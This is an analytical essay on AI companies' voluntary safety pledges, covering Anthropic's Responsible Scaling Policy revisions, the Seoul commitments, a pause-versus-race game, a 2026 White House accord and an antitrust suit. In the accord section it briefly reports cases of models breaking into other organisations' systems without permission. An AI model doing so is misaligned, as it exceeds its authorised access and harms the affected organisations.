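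The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI the highest at 83 per cent and Apple the lowest at 13 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. Apple had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff, so its low score may be partly due to how little time it had.

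Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about half the available points.

A company that scores zero here may still protect its weights. Suppose company A keeps its weights on isolated machines, lets only six people use them and tells nobody, while company B publishes a blog post about its strict access rules. A scores 0 and B scores 1, even if A's weights are far safer. A also has a decent reason for its silence, since a detailed account of how it catches disloyal employees could help them avoid being caught. Some of the sixteen companies largely don't develop their own models, so they may have few weights to protect.

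The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This was fair to the companies, since each could improve its score by disclosing more, but a score of 1 therefore depends on the company's own description of what it does.

A missing document is much stronger evidence of a broken promise for one commitment, in which companies promised to publish reports on their significant new models, including the models' limitations and the results of safety tests. If a company released a model within the scope of that commitment and no report can be found, it has probably broken the promise. Wang and colleagues point out that this was the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish such information. For the other seven, they recommend that future pledges require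 companies to report after six months on what they have done, and in particular on whether they have changed anything because of the pledge.

### The record in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Comparing these grades with the earlier percentages can't show whether companies have improved, because the reviewers judged general safety practice using their own weighting of the evidence, whereas Wang and colleagues counted items from a list.

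The institute also surveyed the nine companies, and five answered. Their answers help when public documents don't mention a policy. OpenAI, for example, replied that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law requires it to report some of them anyway. From public documents alone, a researcher could have said only that they had found no such policy. But the survey is less reliable when a company's answer reflects well on itself. The index describes Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own response.

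Companies have made visible progress on sharing information, one of the few 2023 commitments that a company can't keep alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information. It didn't name the companies or describe what they had shared, so some members could have contributed nothing.

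Three years after the first seven companies committed to protecting model weights, the public can't tell which of them are keeping that commitment. The institute did not try to assess how much companies spend on this protection, because they rarely disclose it.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed the Seoul commitments, so the reviewers' complaint that these companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause is also relevant to those commitments. One reviewer, computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the Future of Life Institute's online summary that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have no "robust commitments against releasing AIs they assess to be highly dangerous".

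That may fairly describe the companies' own policies, but all three did make a commitment of this kind in Seoul. Changing a policy doesn't withdraw a separate pledge, and Anthropic was still citing the Seoul commitments on its hub in July 2026, five months after it rewrote its policy. If the promise to stop can't "evolve" away, Anthropic is still bound by it. The newsletter's criticism is stronger if it means that the promise isn't robust, since each company sets its own thresholds.

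A company breaks the promise to stop only if it goes ahead with a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds, and neither the index nor the newsletter shows that one of the four has done so. Paragraph IV also requires each company to set out processes for continuing with a model only if it judges that the remaining risks would stay below its thresholds, which is easier to check. A company that has rewritten its framework to let it continue above those thresholds, for instance if a rival has already done so, may have fallen short of the Seoul commitments before releasing anything.

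## Does a change of circumstances, or a rival's conduct, release a company?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that the danger from AI depends on several developers, so the world might be no safer if only one developer paused. Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its promise. No single body could have released the company from that promise, so its defence must rest on the policy's own terms, a change in circumstances, or its rivals' conduct.

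### From a promise to pause to a set of conditions

In the first version of its policy (September 2023), Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and set safeguards for each. It committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards. It expected the requirements for the next level to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

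Anthropic allowed a model to move to a lower level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But it wrote in a footnote that the effects of other companies' language models didn't count, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 per cent without AI. A rival's careless model raises it to 5 per cent, and a similar model from company A would raise it further, to 5.5 per cent. Under the 2023 footnote, A has to ignore the rival, so its model adds about 4 points to the original 1 per cent. If A treats the rival's model as part of the background, its own adds only half a point. The rival can make the same calculation about A, in which case neither company counts as responsible for most of the danger they create together.

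By May 2025 Anthropic had partly reversed its position. In version 2.2, it wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the part from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

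In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's remaining duties to delay are in an appendix about competitors.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | When it can't meet the safeguards for a model's level | When neither the required safeguards nor interim measures are in place | For its most capable models, in two situations that depend on competitors |
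| Whether rivals' models count | No | They may justify lower safeguards | They may be part of the case for going ahead |
| What Anthropic must do if it relies on a rival's conduct | Only an extreme emergency would justify this; consult governments | Admit the overall risk and lobby for regulation | Compare itself with competitors in a risk report, which the board and the Trust must approve if the comparison is important |

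### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' complaint

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave fuller reasons when it published the new policy. It said its danger thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question. Meanwhile, US politics had turned away from safety regulation. Anthropic also feared that no company could achieve the strictest safeguards by itself, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND which says that security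 against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible".

Defenders of the change also worry that if a strict trigger requires Anthropic to stop work when it finds a model dangerous, its staff will have a strong motive to find the model safe. The worry is reasonable, but it is at least as good a reason to have someone outside the company decide whether the trigger has been met as it is to remove the trigger.

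The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies making equivalent ones, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. Critics there also say Anthropic's staff had told them to hold the company to it.

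If that is accurate, these critics have a stronger complaint than people who only read the policy, because the staff invited them to count on it. How much Anthropic owes them also depends on what they did as a result. An engineer who turned down another job because of the pause commitment has a stronger complaint than someone who defended the company online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has hardly any complaint of this kind. In a remark quoted in the LessWrong version of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he denied ever having the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy.

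### Does a power to amend cover this change?

In 2023 Anthropic warned that its policy "will evolve over time", but it expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case it would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as it could. Anthropic did not claim such an emergency in February 2026, when it made what Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet.

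A company that describes such a narrow exception gives readers reason to think ordinary competition isn't an exception. Anthropic can reply that it only "expected" most updates to be small, and that a forecast isn't a promise. That reply has some force, but Anthropic made the forecast in a document it said was meant to establish "clear expectations", so readers could fairly give the forecast some weight.

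Whether readers could foresee a change also depends on when they read the policy. An engineer who joined Anthropic in November 2023 could have read that rivals' models were no excuse. One who joined in June 2025 could have read that a reckless rival might lead the company to lower its safeguards. Only the second engineer had fair warning of a change much like the one the company made.

Even the 2025 footnote doesn't quite cover the rewrite, because it applied only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without proper safeguards. Anthropic didn't rely on that exception. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others press ahead, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Changing a rule well before it requires a pause has some merit, since a change made the week before would look like an evasion,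 but it also means that Anthropic gave up the commitment while it could still keep it.

Anthropic could therefore change its policy, because it had the power to amend it. But the engineer from 2023 can still object that they had no warning the company might drop the central promise because of competition.

### What counts as a change of circumstances?

Suppose Daniel's clinic closes in the third week. Ruth no longer has to drive him there, even if he never releases her, because the drives wouldn't do what either of them wanted. She would still have to drive him if the Friday traffic got worse, because she knew about the traffic when she made her offer, and it was part of the reason Daniel needed a driver.

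Thomas Hobbes drew a similar distinction in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought fear of the other side's failure could void an agreement only if the fear arose from something that happened after the agreement was made, since whatever didn't stop someone from promising should not excuse them from performing. The law of treaties also sets strict limits. A state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to withdraw from a treaty only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

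Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a member of Anthropic's board described the older kind of commitment as tying the company to the mast. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to beg for release when he heard the Sirens. The crew were right to ignore him, but if the ship had caught fire, they should have untied him. Anthropic needs to show that its reasons in 2026 were more like an emergency of that kind than like the temptation the commitment was meant to guard against.

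Anthropic foresaw that the strictest safeguards would be difficult. It says it recognised from the start that it would probably struggle to achieve some of them alone, and in 2023 it warned that others might require research breakthroughs. It had also promised to pause if it couldn't meet its own requirements, so the difficulty of meeting them can't be a reason to cancel the pause.

Anthropic had partly foreseen the trouble with its tests as well. In 2023 it called evaluations of dangerous capabilities "fundamentally difficult", though it says the thresholds turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Ambiguous results didn't prevent it from keeping its commitment, because version 2.2 required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. The ambiguity mainly made it harder to use test results to persuade governments and other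 companies to act, as Anthropic had hoped to do.

Anthropic's best argument for release is that the politics changed. When it wrote its first policy, Britain, the European Union and the United States were all discussing rules for AI, and the company hoped to coordinate with governments by the time the hardest safeguards became necessary. A turn against regulation was harder to foresee than competition between AI companies. But Anthropic didn't make the pause depend on regulation. Likewise, Ruth may have hoped that the council would start a free bus to the clinic by March, but she is still bound by her promise if it doesn't.

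Whether the commitment had lost its purpose depends on what the purpose was. A pause would still serve the purpose of stopping Anthropic's own models from causing a catastrophe, but it could fail to reduce the danger from the whole industry, because the most careless developers might then determine how fast the industry moves. The 2023 policy fits the narrower purpose better, since Anthropic measured the risk from its own models without counting its rivals' models. Under the broader purpose, the defence becomes available only when a pause would make things worse, and Anthropic changed the policy before it had reached the levels at which it feared it would have to stop.

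### Rivals who don't hold back

Suppose Ruth learns that none of Daniel's other neighbours is helping him. She may find this unfair, but her promise didn't depend on whether they helped. If she and her friend Tom had each agreed to take alternate Fridays on condition that the other did too, she could stop when Tom stopped.

Anthropic's 2023 commitment is more like Ruth's own promise than her arrangement with Tom. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's proposals, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its policy. It called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. It hoped that rivals would compete to be safer, but nothing it wrote there made the commitment depend on their doing so.

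It was also foreseeable that some rivals would refuse. An advocate of such policies wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary commitments were unlikely to be universal. A promise to hold back under competition is of little use if it ends as soon as a competitor doesn't hold back.

It isn't clear that rivals had failed to reciprocate. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Anthropic feared that rivals would race ahead during a pause, but it never paused, so they had no chance to do so. The prediction may well be right, but it is different from finding that rivals had already failed to reciprocate.

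Rivals may also share this fear. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If they mean it, each company might be willing to pause as long as it could trust the others to do the same.

### A game of pausing and racing

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. These invented numbers stand for everything the companies care about, including safety. Unlike in Tossut's prisoner's dilemma, A does better by pausing if B pauses, getting 4 instead of 3, but A doesn't know what B will do.

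Let *p* be the probability that B pauses. If A pauses, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*. If A races, it gets an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3.

Now suppose A can check what B does and commits to pause if B pauses. A gets 4 when B pauses and 2 when B races, an average of 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. That is at least as much as A would get by racing or pausing regardless of what B does. If B has any chance of pausing, it is more than A would get by racing.

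| Probability that B pauses | A races | A pauses regardless | A pauses if B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 9/10 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The conditional commitment also gives B a stronger reason to pause. B gets 4 if both pause. If A pauses regardless, B gets 3 by racing, which is 1 less. If A pauses only when B does, B gets 2 by racing, which is 2 less.

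An unconditional commitment can still be a sensible bet if it changes what others do, as Anthropic hoped. If A's pledge raised the probability that B pauses from 1/2 to 4/5, A would average 3.2 by pausing, compared with 2.5 by racing without a pledge. But the odds get worse with more rivals. If a pause works only when all five of A's rivals join, and each joins independently with probability 9/10, the chance that all five join is about 59 per cent, below 2/3.

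These odds are a reason to think carefully before making an unconditional pledge, but they don't show that a company may abandon one it has made. If everyone knew in 2023 that B was as likely to race as to pause, A learns nothing new by finding the same odds in 2026. A has a better excuse if B's chance of pausing has dropped from 9/10 to 1/5 for reasons nobody expected.

The conditional commitment depends on A being able to check what B does. Suppose B is as likely to pause as to race, and A catches a secret race with probability *q*. A then averages 2 + *q* under the commitment and 2.5 by racing, so it must catch B at least half the time to do as well as it would by racing. Also, if each company promises only to pause if the other does, both can keep racing while waiting for the other to pause first. They could avoid this by agreeing to start pausing on the same day.

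### Commitments that openly depend on rivals

Anthropic made several commitments of this kind in the appendix to version 3.0. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety and delay until it does. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

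Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead is quite demanding, because a company with a lead has something to lose by waiting. But Anthropic did not commit to delaying in the case that worries it most, where several developers are close together and one of them is careless. If even one competitor is careless, Anthropic no longer has a duty to wait until its own safety matches that of the careful developers.

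The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the May 2025 version, its safeguards stayed in force unless a rival's conduct gave it a reason to lower them. Under the February 2026 version, its duties to delay apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to be sure, and says it will then use its best judgment.

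In the game, this protects A better than it reassures B. Suppose B has paused, and A recognises this with probability *r*. If A recognises it, both pause and B gets 4. If A doesn't, A races and B gets 0. B could have had 2 by racing, so it should pause only if *r* is above 1/2. Outside inspections would therefore help a careful company by showing it what its rivals are doing and by showing them that it has paused. The July 2026 version of the policy still has an appendix on competitors, according to Anthropic's contents list.

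A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition makes it harder for two companies to use each other as an excuse, since they can't both be the more protective one. Anthropic's 2025 footnote had no such condition. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by August 2026, so the clause may not last.

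If a company writes down its conditions for delay like this, its duty to delay ends under the commitment's own terms when a condition is no longer met. Nobody who read those terms can then say that the company promised to delay regardless. Readers also learn at the start how little the company has promised.

### Can version 3.0 be squared with Seoul?

Anthropic agreed in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below its own thresholds. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set out a procedure for going ahead even when it judges that systems like its own across the industry pose a high level of risk. It must explain how its risks compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

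On one reading, the two are compatible. Each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could decide that a risk is intolerable only if its own model adds a lot to the existing danger. In the earlier example, A could then tolerate the half point its model adds, even if the total of 5.5 per cent is far too high. Version 3.0 also doesn't require Anthropic to go ahead with anything. In version 3.1, Anthropic made it clearer that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, so it can follow the policy and still keep a separate promise to stop.

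On the other reading, version 3.0 falls short of what Anthropic signed. The Seoul promise concerns the risks of a company's own model, and a rival's release of a similar model doesn't make a dangerous one safer. The companies also agreed to set out processes for continuing only if the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. Anthropic has instead turned its most demanding standards into recommendations that it won't follow alone, and described how it might continue without meeting them. Anthropic is still free to pause, but that doesn't satisfy the promise, because it had that freedom before it signed, just as Ruth was free to drive Daniel before she promised anything.

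The stricter reading fits the wording better, at least for the duty to set out processes, because that duty concerns what a company puts in its framework. Anthropic can still keep the promise to stop by pausing when the promise requires it. It could remove most of the doubt by stating in its policy that the Seoul promise applies whatever its competitors do. If it no longer accepts that promise, it should tell the British and South Korean governments.

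## Are the signatories of the 2026 White House Accord committed jointly or one by one?

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that a developer achieves little by holding back alone. Seven months later it signed the White House accord alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump. If the accord commits its signatories jointly, each company now has the right to demand that the other five keep their commitments. If it commits them one by one, any of the six can leave without asking the others, and Anthropic has gained little of the assurance it said it lacked.

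The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed for their companies and Elon Musk signed for xAI, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. Any of them may have needed board approval, before or after signing, to commit their company.

### What the companies agreed to do

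The accord describes four layers of controls and audits. First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially with regard to cybersecurity and biological or chemical threats. It also has to keep its models from breaking into computer systems. Second, a team inside the company checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

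The clause about break-ins was a response to recent events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets up no certification. A company that left would therefore face no sanction under the accord itself, whether its commitment was joint or individual.

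### "Joint" in the title, "each" in the text

The subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is the best evidence that the companies committed themselves together, but it isn't very strong. Suppose six shopkeepers sign one letter, headed "Joint commitment", saying that each will clear the snow outside her own shop. The heading is accurate, because they wrote and signed the letter together. But if one of them later stops clearing her snow, it isn't obvious that she needed the others' permission. It would be different if the letter had said they would hire a snowplough together and split the bill.

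Most of the accord reads as a set of separate commitments, like the letter about separate shops. Its opening says that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and the commitment itself reads "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Each company picks its own auditor and sets up its own board committee, and it could do both even if the other five did nothing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord similarly the next day, writing in a post reproduced by The Western Journal that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to controls and audits, which should make people more confident in the technology "each lab" is building.

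The regular meetings seem more like a joint commitment, because no company can hold them alone and the standards are supposed to come from all six. So the accord is probably a mixture of four parallel commitments and a small joint one. The joint one is also the vaguest, since the published extracts don't specify how often the companies must meet or whether they must follow the standards they agree on. It would therefore be hard to accuse a company that skipped two meetings of breaking the commitment.

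The accord commits the companies "regardless of whether this is required of companies", unlike the White House pledges of 2023, which the companies intended to keep only until similar regulations came into force. The accord says that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps", but it doesn't say that its commitments end when that happens. If Congress passed a weak AI law, a signatory that wanted to leave would find it harder to argue that its commitment had lapsed than under the 2023 pledges.

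A company could still avoid most of the work the accord requires by changing its business. The accord's controls apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", so a company that gave up frontier models would have nothing left to monitor or audit.

### What leaving would take

Suppose Nvidia decides in March 2027 to dismiss its outside auditor and drop the other controls while still building frontier models. Whose permission it needs, if anyone's, depends on whether the signatories made one joint commitment or separate ones.

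| If the accord is ... | Nvidia needs the consent of ... | Who could demand that it carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| Six parallel commitments | Nobody | No other signatory, though people who relied on the pledge may have a complaint |
| Six promises to the president | The president | The president |
| Six promises to the public | The public, which has no way to give it | Perhaps those who took up the assurance |
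| A joint commitment of the six companies | The other five companies | The other five companies |
| A joint commitment that includes the president | The other five and the president | All six of them |

The middle rows can differ in odd ways. If Nvidia made its promise to the president, it would still owe him the audits even if all five rivals agreed to its withdrawal. If the companies alone made a joint commitment, the president's consent would not release Nvidia, and OpenAI could hold Nvidia to the accord over his objection. That last result seems wrong for a document that the White House issued and the president signed, which counts a little against reading the accord as a joint commitment of the companies alone.

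For the four layers, the parallel reading fits the text best. Nvidia could withdraw from them without its rivals' agreement, but it should at least announce its decision, because customers may be relying on the audits. For the meetings, Gilbert's default would apply, and Nvidia would need the others to excuse it. In practice, they would probably offer little resistance if Nvidia had already dropped its controls.

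### Is the president a party or a witness?

Trump may have signed the accord without taking on any obligation, as a witness signs a will. The accord gives him nothing to do, and "our companies" can hardly include the federal government. News reports describe his part differently. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, presents the accord as a pact between the chief executives and Trump, while Mascellino writes that the White House secured a commitment from the companies, which makes the government the recipient.

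He can be a party to the agreement even if it gives him nothing to do. On Gilbert's account, people who make an agreement jointly commit to endorse a plan, and one of them can endorse a plan that only the others will carry out. For example, two parents who agree that their daughter will walk the dog are both parties to that agreement, even if neither of them ever walks the dog.

His later conduct suggests that he is more than a witness, since witnesses don't usually check whether a promise has been kept. The Associated Press reported that on the day of the signing he said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which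 is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

The most natural description is that the companies promised their controls to the president, as head of the government, and that he accepted. He may also have accepted on behalf of the American public. The accord's stated aim is a positive future for "the American people and the world", and he has some claim to speak for the American people but none to speak for the rest of the world.

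If Trump can release a company from the accord, it is easier to leave than its title suggests. Business Standard reports that he has rejected calls to slow AI development and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". He might well release a signatory that told him its audits were helping China catch up. The company would then be free of its promise to the government, though a hospital that had bought its models because of the audits could still complain.

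### What could "morally binding" mean?

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". The phrase isn't in the quoted text, and one signatory's description can't add to what the others agreed to. At most, it is evidence of how the people in the room understood the accord. Amodei sounded more cautious that day. Basu reported him saying that how to address the risks "is still under discussion" and calling the accord only "a start".

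In its strongest sense, the phrase would mean that a company wrongs somebody if it drops its controls without being released or having a good enough reason. That is plausible if the companies made promises to the president, but less so if each only announced its own policy at a shared ceremony. In that case, a company that dropped its controls might wrong only those who relied on the announcement.

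On Gilbert's view, a joint commitment wouldn't automatically be morally binding either, since people can be jointly committed to a plan that nobody morally ought to carry out. Trump's phrase therefore doesn't favour the joint reading, though people might associate joint commitment with being morally bound.

He also said the accord was "almost like a constitution". Unlike most constitutions, though, it has no rules on who may amend it or how.

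### From the signing to December

The companies and the government filled in some of the gaps on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies. CNA lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place. None of the six seems to have withdrawn by the time of that meeting.

Besides the year-end deadline for internal teams and auditors, the companies at the meeting agreed to announce by then a process for putting their controls in place, and they committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the December announcement will include a timetable and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. The steps remain voluntary, and the accord mentions codification only as a possibility.

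The meeting doesn't prove that the commitment is joint. Everybody who would have to consent to new terms was represented and seems to have consented, as a joint commitment would require, but six companies with separate pledges could also have met and each added the same dates to its own pledge. A disagreement would be better evidence. If Google asked the others whether it could hire its auditor in March, or if Meta objected that Google was late, that would suggest they thought they owed the work to each other.

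Coordination through the forum could gradually make the accord more of a joint commitment than it was at signing. If the six companies adopted a common audit standard, and each published its results on the understanding that the rest would too, a company that wanted a weaker audit would be departing from what it had settled with the others, and they could fairly object. For now, the reported phrase is "minimum internal standards", which could equally mean that each company writes its own.

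### "We will do the same"

Two of the signatories had already made matching pledges. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the advance of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. In it he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman replied on X that evaluators with "employee-like access" were "a great idea, and we will do the same". His post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026).

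Suppose Tom tells a group of friends that he will run every morning, and Ruth replies, "Great idea, I'll do the same." If Tom stays in bed on the third day, he hasn't broken a promise to Ruth, and his lapse doesn't excuse her from what she told the group. If he had instead asked, "Shall we run together every morning?" and she had answered, "Yes, let's," he would owe her an explanation.

Altman's reply is much closer to the first conversation. It doesn't make OpenAI's pledge depend on Anthropic's, and he didn't ask Anthropic for anything in return. "The same" most naturally refers to what Anthropic would do, so on this reading the two companies made separate, matching pledges. Anthropic could end its own without OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI would still be answerable to the people it made its pledge to.

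The two companies may have agreed to more in private. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If their representatives settled on evaluators in those talks, the posts only announced an existing agreement. But companies can talk for weeks without agreeing to anything, so the posts by themselves are better evidence of copying than of agreement.

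Both companies have since signed the accord, with Brockman signing for OpenAI seventeen days after Altman's post, and both have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Hiring one may not satisfy the September pledges. An auditor could meet the accord's requirement by visiting twice a year, reading the logs and interviewing the safety team. An evaluator with employee-like access would presumably be there while the company was deciding whether to train or release a model. If OpenAI hires the auditor but never lets an evaluator in, it will have broken its September pledge even though it kept its commitment under the accord.

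### Why a firmer pledge is legally riskier

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, in a federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. They ask for three times their losses and an order to stop the conduct.

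The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit over 'illegal agreement'* quotes their objection to the attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. But according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

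This is a problem for anyone who wants rivals to make firm commitments to each other. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) explains that an agreement to hold back innovation is suspect because each competitor no longer decides alone how far it advances. A joint commitment to slow down would have almost exactly that effect. If OpenAI needed Google's permission to go faster, Google would have a veto over a competitor's product. Such vetoes would give each company the assurance it wants about the others, but they would also be strong evidence of the kind of agreement the plaintiffs allege.

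The content of a commitment matters as much as whether the companies make it jointly. According to Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and sharing threat information lawful. Courts judge such cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. The firm thinks the same rule is a weak defence for a pact to slow innovation, because an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. Two former officials, Álvaro Bedoya of the Federal Trade Commission and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, agree that companies need no antitrust exemption to work together on safety.

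| | Each company decides alone | Rivals decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, audits and sharing threats | Little antitrust risk | Probably lawful |
| Slower development | Even the plaintiffs accept it | The plaintiffs call it illegal, and the defence is weak |

The accord mostly belongs in the top row, since it has no terms on how fast anyone may build models. But an agreement can belong in both rows. If the six companies agreed through the forum not to sell any model without ninety days of outside testing, that safety standard would also delay every new product by up to three months. It would be safer for them to agree on what a good test must show and let each company decide how long to spend on it.

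Leaving every company free to withdraw wouldn't fully protect the group from antitrust law either. A price-fixing agreement is illegal even though its members can't enforce it in court and often cheat on it. So companies can be sued over a pledge even if it is too loose to reassure them that their rivals will keep it.

### The evidence in the case, and its status

The complaint relies almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. Stan reports that it treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' messages the same day as acceptance, and that it describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It doesn't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

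Altman's post shows the weak point in this. He wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier", and then that OpenAI would do the same about evaluators. The first statement is an opinion, which people can share without agreeing to do anything. The second is a promise, but bringing in evaluators doesn't by itself slow anybody down. Musk's message was just "Dario is right". To find an agreement to slow down in these posts, a court would have to read Altman's promise about evaluators as a promise about pacing.

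The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement by senior staff at several AI labs, who said competition was too intense for any one company to slow down by itself. This helps explain why the companies might have wanted a deal. But the staff called on governments to support a worldwide slowdown, and the plaintiffs say they don't mind requests of that kind.

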